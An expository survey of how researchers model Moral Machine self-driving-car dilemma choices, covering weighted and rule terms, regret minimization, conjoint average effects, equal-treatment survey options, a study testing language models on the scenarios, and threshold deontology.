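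For the Moral Machine, Richard Kim's team replaced relationships with characteristics such as age and occupation, since a visitor has no ties to the figures shown. They allowed negative weights and added correlations between weights, but kept the assumption that moral differences are differences in weight. In both versions, a learner can discover that strangers matter more than she thought, but not that an act is forbidden regardless of its benefits.

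Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues left rules of the form "do not X" to future work, along with people who act as if some values cannot be exchanged for others. Other Bayesian models do learn rules. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also described their choice of priors as provisional, so their theory does not depend on the normal distribution that makes absolutists so improbable. A different distribution would allow for much heavier weights, but it would still not allow a rule, because the model measures every good on a single scale.

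### Does fitting utilities assume that people are utilitarians?

Tae Wan Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object that Richard Kim's model treats respondents as utilitarians, but they worried mainly about what engineers would do with the results. They accept inferring utilities if the result is only a summary of what a culture prefers, but think it would be a mistake to conclude that a car ought to act on those preferences. If a culture valued members of an ethnic minority less, a car using that culture's weights would copy the prejudice. The Moral Machine avoided this by leaving out race and ethnicity, but Tae Wan Kim and his co-authors reply that the omission was itself an ethical choice and made the data a less accurate picture of the culture.

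A defender of the model can answer that it only describes choices, and the critics accept that a fitted utility measures preference, not something good in itself such as happiness. The formula does not require visitors to care about total happiness, and a visitor who gives less weight to a person for crossing on red is not counting everyone's happiness equally.

This answers the charge of utilitarianism, but the model still relies on the assumption that visitors would trade any feature for enough of another. That matters little when the model only summarizes choices between groups of five or fewer, where a heavy weight can produce the same choices as a rule. It matters much more if the model is meant to explain how people think, and the 2018 paper claims that it "well-describes how the human mind processes moral dilemmas".

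The critics Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that people's moral reasoning is "fundamentally rule-based". They argue that anyone who can reason that it is wrong for Jane to lie to Mary for no good reason can also reason that it is wrong for Mary to lie to Jane, so they must be applying something general to both cases. This is a fair point against a system that learned each case separately. It has less force against the Moral Machine model, because the model gives every old person the same weight for being old and because a rule can be general without being absolute.

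## Rule terms added to a weighted model of Moral Machine choices

A weighted model can include terms for moral rules alongside its weights on people and animals. If adding a rule improves the predictions, that might be a sign that people follow it. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths tried this in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019; final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2020). They used 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions about dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted one set of weights to everybody, whereas Richard Kim's team had given each visitor separate weights.

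They started with three models of the value v of saving one side. The "utilitarian" model adds up the characters:

v = Σ u_i l_i,

where l_i is the number of characters of type i on that side and u_i is the weight on saving one of them. The "deontological" model ignores who the characters are and adds up principles:

v = Σ λ_m f_m.

Here f_m is 1 if principle m applies to that side and 0 if it doesn't, and λ_m is the principle's strength. The model has two principles, a penalty for a side that the car must swerve to save and a penalty for pedestrians who are crossing illegally. The "hybrid" model combines everything:

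v = Σ u_i l_i + Σ λ_m f_m.

All three use the logit choice rule.

In the preprint, the utilitarian model correctly predicted 71.9% of choices in new dilemmas, the deontological model 63.0% and the hybrid 75.6%. The comparison is a poor test of the moral theories the models are named after. The "utilitarian" model has twenty weights and can give more weight to an executive than to a homeless person, which utilitarianism doesn't require. The "deontological" model has two weights, and when there is no crossing signal it makes the same prediction whoever is on the road. The hybrid's higher accuracy does show that the car's path and the signals help to predict choices, even in a model that already accounts for who is on each side.

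### Checking a simple model against a neural network

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network, a flexible statistical model with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers, on the same information. It did worse than the simple models on small samples but better on large ones, where it reached 76.8%. This means the choices contained predictable patterns that the hybrid model missed.

To find out what a model is missing, researchers usually look at the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data. These gaps, called raw residuals, are partly noise. Let f be the true share of people who would choose one side in a dilemma, y the observed share and g the model's prediction. If the noise has variance σ², the average squared gap is

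E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

The largest gaps are especially misleading when there are many dilemmas. Suppose 100 people answer each dilemma and opinion is evenly divided. A typical chance error is then 5 percentage points, but the largest among 10,000 dilemmas will be about 20 points. A researcher who starts with the largest gaps may spend most of her time trying to explain differences that are due to chance.

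Scientific regret minimization compares the simple model with the network's predictions instead of the data. The network learns from millions of choices, so one odd result has little effect on it. The researcher finds the dilemmas where the network and the simple model disagree most, works out what those dilemmas have in common, adds a term for it to the simple model, refits the model and repeats. "Regret", a term from machine learning, here means errors that a better model could have avoided.

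The hybrid model's largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of the 649 people who answered, 99.4% let the humans die. The hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues then looked at 44 similar dilemmas, with equal numbers of humans and pets, no signal and the car heading for the humans, and found that only 11.3% to 25.5% of respondents let the humans die. A researcher who trusted the data would have to explain why people put pets first in this one case.

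Agrawal and colleagues call the result noise, but it can't be ordinary sampling error. If the true figure were 17%, the observed figure would be more than 50 standard errors away. A recording fault, or one visitor or program answering repeatedly, is a likelier explanation. The comparison with the network still exposed the problem, but the problem was bad data, which the equation above doesn't describe.

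The method also depends on the network making different mistakes from the simple model. If f̂ is the network's prediction, the average squared disagreement between the two is

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²].

Agrawal and colleagues argue that the network is a better guide than the data when the last two terms average less than σ². In their simulations with a known curve, the network became the better guide once the dataset was large enough. But the condition can also hold when the network is no help. If the network copied the simple model exactly, the last two terms would add up to −(f − g)², which is always less than σ², yet comparing the two models would show no differences. In practice, they waited until the network predicted better than the simple model, which rules out an exact copy, although mistakes that both models make will still go unnoticed.

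### Finding the humans-before-animals term

The hybrid model and the network disagreed most when the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and a pet was crossing legally on the other side. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier conference paper using 12,478,340 decisions, gives five examples. The last column of the table below shows how much the model would have to add to the person's score to match the visitors' choices, calculated with the logit rule.

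| Person against pet | Visitors who saved the person | Hybrid model | Network | Missing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman, cat | 77.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% | 1.6 |
| Baby in stroller, cat | 82.6% | 42.5% | 80.1% | 1.9 |
| Male doctor, dog | 68.8% | 30.7% | 70.7% | 1.6 |
| Man, cat | 69.2% | 30.8% | 73.4% | 1.6 |
| Old woman, cat | 67.0% | 30.6% | 62.2% | 1.5 |

In each case, the model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference between its weights for the person and the pet. The model has to use the same penalties in every dilemma, and most dilemmas are between humans, where a red light strongly affects visitors' choices. The light affected their choices less when they had to choose between a person and a cat.

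Raising every human's weight by 1.6 would correct these five predictions but make others wrong. When one group of humans was larger than the other, each extra person would add 1.6 more to the score. The preference for humans over pets would also grow steeply with group size, which doesn't fit the visitors' choices. When the car was heading for a man and there was no signal, 79% of visitors saved him over a dog, which corresponds to a score of about 1.3. Two men against two dogs should therefore score at least 2.6, and about 93% of visitors should save the men. Most of the 44 dilemmas similar to the outlier must have had at least two characters on each side, yet the share who saved the humans never rose above 89%.

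A fixed bonus for the human side, however many humans are on it, fits these choices better, so Agrawal and colleagues added a term that applies whenever the choice is between humans and animals. They found a similar pattern for age and eventually added six terms at once, matching the six themes that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the scenarios. With these themes as extra inputs, the network learned faster from small samples but did no better on large ones, which suggests that it had already learned the themes from the characters.

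A more conventional search missed the pattern. Agrawal and colleagues started with a Bayesian model of 1,562 terms, including combinations of two or three features, and repeatedly removed those that weren't significant. The final model was 75.8% accurate, slightly less than the hybrid with the six new terms. Its terms combined at most three features, too few to identify dilemmas with only humans on one side and only animals on the other, which requires combining all twenty character types.

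Three more rounds added finer distinctions, such as doctors against other people, and let each term depend on the signal and the car's path.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| With six themes | 76.0% |
| With finer distinctions | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Ceiling | 80.4% |

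The ceiling is the accuracy of a lookup table that predicts the majority's choice in each dilemma. Agrawal and colleagues measured this accuracy on the same answers they used to build the table, so the ceiling is too high. If only one person answered a dilemma, the table always predicts that person's choice correctly. The final model and the network may therefore be closer to the best possible accuracy than they appear.

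The final model has about 210 weights, and the preprint doesn't report how much the humans-before-animals term improved accuracy on its own. In the conference paper, the six themes raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%, while the network reached 77.4%. This gain of 0.8 percentage points is twice the gain in the preprint, so small differences in accuracy evidently depend on the sample and the test.

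### Three preregistered experiments

Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings on new participants, because patterns found by searching a large dataset can be due to chance. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged 28 dilemmas. Fourteen tested the findings, nine added variety, and five checked attention by offering a choice between killing everyone and saving everyone. The researchers excluded anyone who more than once chose to kill everyone.

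Moral Machine visitors seemed not to favor criminals over animals as they did other humans, and one experiment tested this pattern. Participants chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. The researchers also varied who was in the car's path and whether the person was crossing legally, illegally or without a signal. Depending on the version, 63% to 78% of participants saved the criminal, while 79% to 91% saved the other men. All 18 comparisons between the criminal and another man were statistically significant.

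Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people exclude criminals from a protection that they give to other humans. But the experiment would have had the same result if people only gave criminals a lower weight. The evidence for a separate exception comes from the model, which already gave criminals a low weight and still needed an extra term. Visitors to the Moral Machine website had been much harsher than the new participants, with only 37% to 56% saving the criminal in the same dilemmas. The new participants also saved criminals less often than other people, but weights from the website would have badly underestimated how often these participants saved humans.

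In another experiment, participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. In an additive model the two adults cancel out, so both versions should give the same result. On the website, the results were roughly the same except when the child's side was crossing illegally. With a boy in the car's path, 64% of visitors saved him when he was alone, but only 52% when an adult was with him. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for not knowing better but blame the adult.

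They predicted a difference in the four comparisons where the child's side was crossing illegally and no difference in the other eight. Three of those four differences were significant, as was one of the other eight. However, the preprint's supplement lists higher survival rates with an adult present, such as 71% against 64% for the boy in the car's path. Either someone swapped the column headings or the experiment found the opposite of the effect on the website. The significance tests can't settle this, because they show only that the percentages differ.

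The remaining experiment tested crossings without a signal, in which participants chose between a man and a woman or between an athlete and a large person. Agrawal and colleagues expected that someone in the car's path with no signal would usually be saved about as often as the average for legal and illegal crossers. But they predicted that men and large people, whom visitors had tended to save less often, would be saved less often than that average. All eight predictions held. For example, 14% of participants saved a man in the car's path when there was no signal, compared with an average of 25% across legal and illegal crossings.

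The suggested explanation is motivated reasoning. Participants who wanted to save the woman may have persuaded themselves that the man was crossing illegally, although nobody asked them what they assumed. The logit rule could account for part of the effect without motivated reasoning. The final model's general weight on the signal is 1.115. If a green signal adds that much to the man's score and a red one subtracts it, a 14% chance of saving him becomes 33% on green and 5% on red. The average is 19%, which is 5 points above the original 14%. This gap almost disappears for chances near one half, and participants' choices about women and athletes also showed no significant gap. An additive model therefore predicts the same asymmetry, but for the man it is only about half as large as the one observed.

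### Does a finite term count as a rule?

Agrawal and colleagues call the humans-before-animals term a deontological principle, "a moral rule independent of the consequences of the action". In their final model, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, so almost all of the preference for the man comes from the added terms. If the car is heading for him and there is no signal, the humans-before-animals term adds 1.034, a related term for humans in the car's path adds 0.828, and the penalty for swerving subtracts 0.427. The total score is about 1.44, which gives an 81% chance that a visitor saves him, close to the observed 79%.

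Each extra dog subtracts another 0.333. If the same terms applied to unequal groups, the chance of saving the man would fall to 53% against five dogs and 44% against six. The model's "rule" is a fixed bonus that enough dogs can outweigh, so it is neither a side constraint nor lexical priority. Unlike an ordinary weight, it doesn't grow with the number of humans.

The other new terms match the label even less well. They include a preference for fit people over large people, which no familiar deontological theory recommends, and a bonus for saving the larger group, which a utilitarian would want. Agrawal and colleagues offer another interpretation in the conference paper, based on Amos Tversky's research on how people compare options. When two groups differ in one obvious way, that difference may attract attention and count for more. People could then favour humans especially strongly when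 choosing directly between humans and animals, without following a rule.

Fitting one set of weights to everybody can also hide differences between people. With the car heading for him, 81% of the website's visitors saved a man over a dog when he was crossing legally, and 66% did so when he was crossing illegally. Everyone may have similar, moderate weights and be less likely to save the man when he crosses illegally. Or perhaps 60% of visitors always save him, while the other 40% save him about half the time when he crosses legally and 15% of the time when he doesn't. Both explanations produce the same totals, so a model fitted to the totals can't distinguish a population that makes trade-offs from one in which most people follow an absolute rule.

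Pooling people's choices can make a model need a rule term to fit the data. Suppose every visitor adds up weights, but 60% put a very heavy weight on humans. A red light will change few of their choices between humans and pets, because the totals are far apart, but it will change many of their choices between two groups of humans. A single set of additive weights for the whole population can't fit both kinds of dilemma. A network would detect this pattern, and a researcher might then add a rule that nobody in the population follows.

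The data do set an upper limit on how many people hold an absolute rule that every human life comes before animal life. Someone who held that rule would save a criminal over a dog, even if the criminal was crossing illegally and the car had to swerve to save him. In that case, 37% of the website's visitors and 63% of the experiment's participants saved the criminal. Apart from careless clicks, the share of each group who hold the rule can't be higher than that. It could be much lower, because many of those who saved the criminal might have chosen differently if the alternative had been saving fifty dogs.

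The improvement from 75.6% to 76.8% is therefore good evidence that the combined choices of millions of visitors don't follow a simple sum of weights, but it is weak evidence on whether any of them has a rule in mind. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the basic form of their model may be wrong, and that researchers may need a systematic way to find the right one. In their conference paper, they ask whether people who refuse to push one man to save five would still refuse, with the same confidence, if a million lives were at stake. Moral Machine data can't be used to answer that question, however many terms a model has.

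Researchers can fit a separate model to each person if they collect enough answers. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) did this with a task unrelated to morality. Participants made 96 choices between pairs of invented products, guided by four experts whose reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. A language model proposed the changes to the simple model, replacing what Binz and colleagues call the "method of staring", in which researchers inspect the errors until they notice a pattern.

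One of the simple models they started from was take-the-best, a form of lexical priority in which a person follows the most reliable expert and consults the next only to break a tie. In their program, this rule is a weighted sum with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so lower-ranked experts can never outvote a higher one, just as five pets could never outweigh a human with a weight of 6. Several of the models that emerged gave extra weight to the best expert, so they could reproduce take-the-best, ordinary weighing or something in between.

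## What average effects from moral conjoint surveys show

Awad and colleagues produced the Moral Machine's best-known results by treating the website as a conjoint survey, in which people choose between options whose attributes vary at random. They calculated how much each attribute changed the chance that visitors would spare a group. They did not fit a weighted model or need to assume that visitors add up weights, so their results cannot show whether visitors do.

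Their measure was the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced it in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014) to study choices between options that differ in many ways at once. In one of their surveys, people chose between pairs of invented presidential candidates described by eight attributes, including religion, profession, income and age.

### Defining the AMCE

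Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, define the AMCE for options with three attributes, A, B and C, each of which is either 0 or 1. Let Y_i(abc, a′b′c′) be 1 if person i chooses option abc over option a′b′c′, and 0 if she doesn't. Then

AMCE_A = E[Y_i(1BC, A′B′C′) − Y_i(0BC, A′B′C′)].

E is the average over respondents and over random values of all the attributes written in capital letters. The effect is how much more often people choose a randomly drawn option over a randomly drawn opponent when the option's A changes from 0 to 1.

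The AMCE for an attribute lets the opposing group's value of that attribute vary at random. The AMCE for being young, for example, compares how often young and old groups are saved against opponents of any age. Bansak and colleagues say that some applied researchers have confused this with the share of people who would save a young group over an old one.

If the survey draws every attribute independently, the analyst can estimate the AMCE by taking the share of A = 1 options that people chose and subtracting the share of A = 0 options that they chose. This works under three assumptions. First, people's answers must not depend on the questions they have already seen. Second, their answers must not depend on which option comes first on the screen. Third, the attributes must be random, with every combination of interest having some chance of appearing.

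In the Moral Machine, passengers never have a crossing signal, so Awad and colleagues compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenarios without signals. They also reweighted the data because the site showed these scenarios more often than the others. Because many visitors played several sessions, they ran a separate analysis using only each visitor's first complete session, where earlier answers had less chance to influence later ones.

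The AMCE is a valid average however respondents decide, whether they add up weights or give some attributes lexical priority over others. Hainmueller and colleagues present this as an advantage of the method.

### Nine effects and three clusters of countries

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the sizes of all nine effects. The last column below converts each effect into an approximate share of choices.

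| Preference | AMCE | Choices that went this way |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Legal over illegal crossers | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over large people | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

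The conversion is possible because the two sides in these comparisons always have opposite values. Humans always face pets, so if visitors spare the humans 79% of the time, they spare the pets 21% of the time, and the difference is 58 points. The definition above instead assumes a random opponent. If half of the humans faced other humans and half of the pets faced other pets, visitors with the same preferences would spare humans about 65% of the time and pets about 35%, and the effect would fall to 0.29. Awad and colleagues later added a few scenarios to the site in which both sides had the same value, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these scenarios equal weight would halve five of the nine effects.

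The effect sizes also don't rank the preferences the way the table suggests. Each of the first three effects comes from its own set of scenarios. In the age scenarios, both groups have the same number of characters, so a visitor never has to choose between saving younger people and saving more people. Suppose a visitor cares first about species, then about numbers, then about age, and uses everything else to break ties. She would always save the humans in the species scenarios, the larger group in the number scenarios and the younger group in the age scenarios. All three effects would be exactly 1, even though she puts species above numbers and numbers above age. Only the random scenario, one in every thirteen, regularly sets these considerations against each other.

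Awad and colleagues found that visitors' characteristics made little difference to their preferences. Men favoured women slightly less than women did, and more religious visitors favoured humans over pets slightly more, but age, education, gender, income, politics and religion each changed every effect by less than 0.1. No group they examined reversed any preference. This is evidence that the averages do not combine opposite preferences from, say, rich and poor visitors. It does not show how much people disagree within each group.

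Countries differed more. For each of the 130 countries with enough visitors, Awad and colleagues put the nine effects on a common scale and used a clustering program to group countries with similar patterns. It produced three clusters:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

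The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one, and the preference for people of higher status followed the same pattern. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and strong preferences for women and fit people. Visitors from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally. The preference for saving more lives was stronger in countries with individualistic cultures.

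Putting the effects on a common scale makes small differences in weak preferences count as much as large differences in strong ones, so the clusters show which countries have similar patterns, but not how far apart the countries are. The differences also don't show in which countries people follow rules. A weaker preference for humans over pets in one country could mean that fewer people there always put humans first, or that just as many do but everyone else cares more about pets.

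### When the average and the majority disagree

A small example shows what an AMCE looks like when people have strict priorities. Suppose a survey asks which of two groups to save, and randomly assigns each group an age (young or old), a size (large or small) and a signal (crossing legally or illegally). One respondent saves the young group whenever the ages differ. If the ages are the same, she decides by size, and if the sizes are also the same, she decides by signal.

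Changing a group from old to young raises her chance of saving it by 1/2. If the other group is old, she always saves a young group, but she saves an old one only half the time, because the ages tie and the other attributes decide. If the other group is young, she saves a young group half the time and never saves an old one. Size has the same effect when the ages tie, which happens in half of the pairs, and no effect otherwise. The signal matters only in the quarter of pairs where age and size both tie.

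| Attribute's place in her priorities | Share of pairs where it can matter | Change in her chance of choosing a group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Third | 1/4 | 1/8 |

With three two-valued attributes, someone who gave 4 points for youth, 2 for size and 1 for crossing legally, and then added them up, would always make the same choices as someone following the rule. Because the AMCE depends only on choices, her effects would also be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

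Now suppose that two people out of five put youth first, as she does. The other three put age last and, when all else is equal, would rather save the old. The AMCE of being young is

(2/5)(1/2) − (3/5)(1/8) = 0.125.

The average effect favours the young, although most respondents favour the old. It also depends on how the survey pairs the groups. The people in the table below are the same throughout.

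| Pairs in the survey | Effect of being young |
|---|---|
| Both groups drawn at random | +0.125 |
| Young always against old, other attributes random | +0.25 |
| Young always against old, other attributes equal | −0.20 |

In the last row, everybody has to decide on age alone, and the majority's choice determines the result. An effect therefore describes how a population answers a particular survey.

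In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) objected that political scientists often read AMCEs as the preferences of a majority. They showed that an AMCE can point the opposite way from what most people want, even when every respondent is perfectly rational. Bansak and colleagues explain that this can happen because an AMCE works like a Borda count, a voting system in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. The respondent above ranks the four young groups first to fourth out of eight and the four old groups fifth to eighth. The average ranks are 2.5 and 6.5, and the gap of 4, divided by the eight possible groups, gives her effect of 1/2. The AMCE averages these effects across respondents, so a minority with large gaps can outweigh a majority with small gaps in the other direction.

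Bansak and colleagues accept this but consider it a strength. In real elections, candidates differ in many ways, so a preference that matters only between otherwise equal candidates changes few votes. They give the example of right-handed voters who prefer a right-handed candidate when all else is equal. Nearly everyone might share this preference, yet it would hardly affect an election, and the AMCE would correctly be close to zero. They prove that an AMCE equals the average change in a candidate's share of the vote if the survey matches the voters and candidates in question. They also reviewed 82 articles on voting and found that 87% studied vote shares or the equivalent for individual voters.

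The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics and disagree about which question is worth asking. Bansak and colleagues have a good answer for elections, but it applies less well to moral surveys, where nobody is standing for office and the researcher usually wants to know what people believe. When Awad and colleagues told policymakers that there would be strong public agreement with saving the many, they were claiming that many people agree. But their figure of about 76% is a share of choices. It could result from three-quarters of visitors always saving the larger group and the rest never doing so, or from everyone saving the larger group three-quarters of the time.

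What Bansak and colleagues call the intensity of a preference measures only how often an attribute overrides the others in the survey. If the designers added an attribute that the respondent cared about more than age, her effects for age, size and signal would all halve. Suppose one person would never save an old group over a young one, whatever the difference in numbers, and another would do so if the old group had fifty more people. Both have the same effect for age unless the survey includes groups that large.

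The share of people who favour an attribute would be more useful here, but Bansak and colleagues conclude that a conjoint survey of ordinary size cannot estimate it, because each respondent answers too few questions. Political scientists have since developed ways to estimate an effect for each respondent and to identify which preferences people tend to hold together. These methods would be difficult to apply to the Moral Machine. A session has two age scenarios, so a person's age effect estimated from those alone can only be −1, 0 or 1.

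Averaging over the other attributes can also hide rules. The search for missing terms in the previous section found that crossing on red counted heavily in choices between people but less in choices between a person and a pet. A single effect for legality averages these two results together. Researchers can calculate the effect separately for each kind of scenario, as Awad and colleagues did for passengers and pedestrians, but this requires knowing in advance where to split the data.

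Careless answers shrink every effect. If people click on the wrong picture with probability e, an effect of size d becomes

(1 − 2e)d.

Someone who always means to save humans over pets but misclicks one time in ten has an effect of 0.8, the same as someone who clicks carefully and chooses to save the humans nine times out of ten. Careless clicking could therefore make people in some countries look more willing to accept trade-offs than they are. It can't explain the clusters by itself, because it would weaken all nine effects, and the Southern cluster has some weaker effects and some stronger ones.

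### Adding an option to treat people equally

Every Moral Machine visitor has to choose which of two groups to spare. A visitor who thinks a car should ignore age and status can't say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this forced choice made people appear to prefer inequality when they do not.

In their first study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered general questions about how to program self-driving cars. Half of them had to choose, for instance, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7% chose to save the women. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

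Only the third option avoided the word "kill", and some people might have preferred it for that reason alone. To check, Bigman and Gray ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the given feature. The table shows the share who chose the equal option in each study. Bigman and Gray report some of these figures, and Paulo and colleagues take the rest from the supplement.

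| Feature | Equal treatment, first wording | Equal treatment, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Age | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Number of people | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The new wording considerably changed responses about age and numbers, but 88.8% of participants still wanted cars to ignore fitness and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. The law was an exception, with 53.1% preferring to save people who obeyed it.

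In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considers age, gender and status. This choice combines the personal features, so someone who wants cars to save children but is appalled at saving executives before homeless people would probably still reject the second car.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered that the wording still mattered, because the third option could just as accurately be described as a car that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people, which sounds much less attractive. They also argued that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when choosing, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

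They then reported an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After a session, visitors could adjust nine sliders, one for each preference, with the middle position giving both sides equal importance. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, younger people and legal crossers remained strong. For gender, fitness, passengers and swerving, the most common position was the middle, which fits the small effects in the original results. The sliders clearly conflicted with the scenario choices only on status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but most often put the slider in the middle.

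The sliders are weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of people. Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the choices they had just made, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict those choices. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the analysis with only those who had moved the slider in question. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on people who left the slider alone, but those who moved it only a little could still have been influenced by where it started.

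Both methods show that many people would reject the preference about status that their choices revealed, and that most people want cars to save more lives. The results differ mainly on age. 61% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equality under the more neutral wording, while slider users most often favoured the young.

Bigman and Gray found effects in the same directions as the Moral Machine's but of different sizes, although they say their two-option questions closely matched its results. When they asked about gender alone, 87.7% of people saved women, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine website saved women in only about 56% of choices. People with a faint leaning and people with a strong conviction give the same answer to a question about one feature. On the website, other features also varied, and visitors who thought gender irrelevant may have ignored it, which would have pulled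 the effect towards zero.

People who choose equality may be following a rule. Germany's ethics commission prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age, and someone who agrees may think that a child's youth is no reason to save her, not even one with a small weight. But Paulo and colleagues point out that participants may have understood the option in different ways. Some may have meant that the car should ignore personal features and stay on course, and others that it should choose at random. Random choice would often kill the larger group, which hardly anyone wanted. Others may have wanted to leave the decision to experts. Without knowing which they meant, an analyst cannot assume that everyone who chose equality holds the same rule.

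### Language models as respondents

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested Moral Machine scenarios on 52 language models, all of which have since been followed by newer ones. Each model read between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios as text and had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2" for each. The researchers then calculated the same nine effects as for humans.

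Many models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, often more strongly than people did. For versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, both effects were above 0.9. Other preferences varied widely, even between versions of the same model. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers (an effect of −0.7), while a later version favoured pedestrians (+0.7).

bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe the strongest effects as an excessive emphasis on certain principles. But they compared single models with an average over millions of people. The human effect of 0.58 for species combines visitors who nearly always saved the humans with others who often saved the pets. Any one visitor who always saved the humans would have an effect of 1, and by this standard she would look excessive too. A fairer comparison would set each model beside the spread of individual people.

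The same problem affects their overall measure of how closely a model matches human judgment. They treat the nine effects as coordinates and calculate the distance

√Σ(m_k − h_k)²,

where m_k is the model's effect for attribute k and h_k is the human one. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, had a distance of 0.6, and the median was 0.9 for commercial models and 1.2 for openly available ones.

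A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would have zero for all nine effects. Its distance from the human values in the table above would be about 1.07, which is smaller than the typical open model's. A model that always sided with the human majority on species, number, age, status, fitness and gender, and ignored everything else, would have a distance of about 1.65. By this measure, random answers are therefore closer to human answers than perfect agreement with the majority on those six themes.

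Larger open models were closer to human judgments (the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54), but the distance does not show how a model's judgments differed from human ones. Some small models had effects near zero on several attributes, which could mean that their answers were erratic rather than balanced. Others reversed human preferences. The human values are also uncertain, because the paper gives the human effect for number as 0.6 in one place and 0.7 in another, while Paulo and colleagues report 0.51 from the original study.

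The models' effects also come from forced choices. An effect near zero for status could come from a model that consistently disregards status or from one that favours executives in half of the scenarios and homeless people in the other half. bin Ahmad and Takemoto also interpret the models' strong preference for larger groups as a utilitarian bias, but a model that always saves the larger group has an effect of 1 whether its answers follow a fixed rule about group size or a weighted sum of lives.

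## Experiments that vary the number of lives saved

The Moral Machine's groups are too small to show how many lives it would take to change the mind of someone who refuses to sacrifice one person. Psychologists have tested larger numbers with short written stories in which the lives at stake range from two to billions. In most of these experiments, more people accept a killing when it saves more lives. Some of the researchers interpret this pattern as threshold deontology, and the philosophical arguments about that view help clarify what would count as evidence for it.

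### Why have a threshold, and where?

The legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture, which became a chapter of his book *Placing Blame* (1997). As Alexander explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore thinks killing or torturing an innocent person becomes permissible, and perhaps required, once enough lives are at stake.

The main argument for a threshold is that the alternatives seem worse. Suppose a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless A tortures one innocent person. An absolutist has to say that A must let them die, and Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a truly moral person would not even consider the torture, while Bernard Williams thought that such cases lie beyond morality and people simply act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy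 treats Anscombe's and Williams's answers as evasions. It adds that thresholds may limit permissions as well as bans. If morality normally lets people put their own projects first, that permission may lapse when enough is at stake. This wider use makes thresholds look less ad hoc. The entry credits Shelly Kagan (2019) with distinguishing several varieties of the view.

Alexander objects that any particular threshold is arbitrary. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* illustrates the problem with a series of acts. Terrorists threaten to kill their hostages unless you murder someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so murder must become right at some number of lives saved. But there seems to be no reason to favour that number over the next one, and the difference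 between right and wrong shouldn't be arbitrary.

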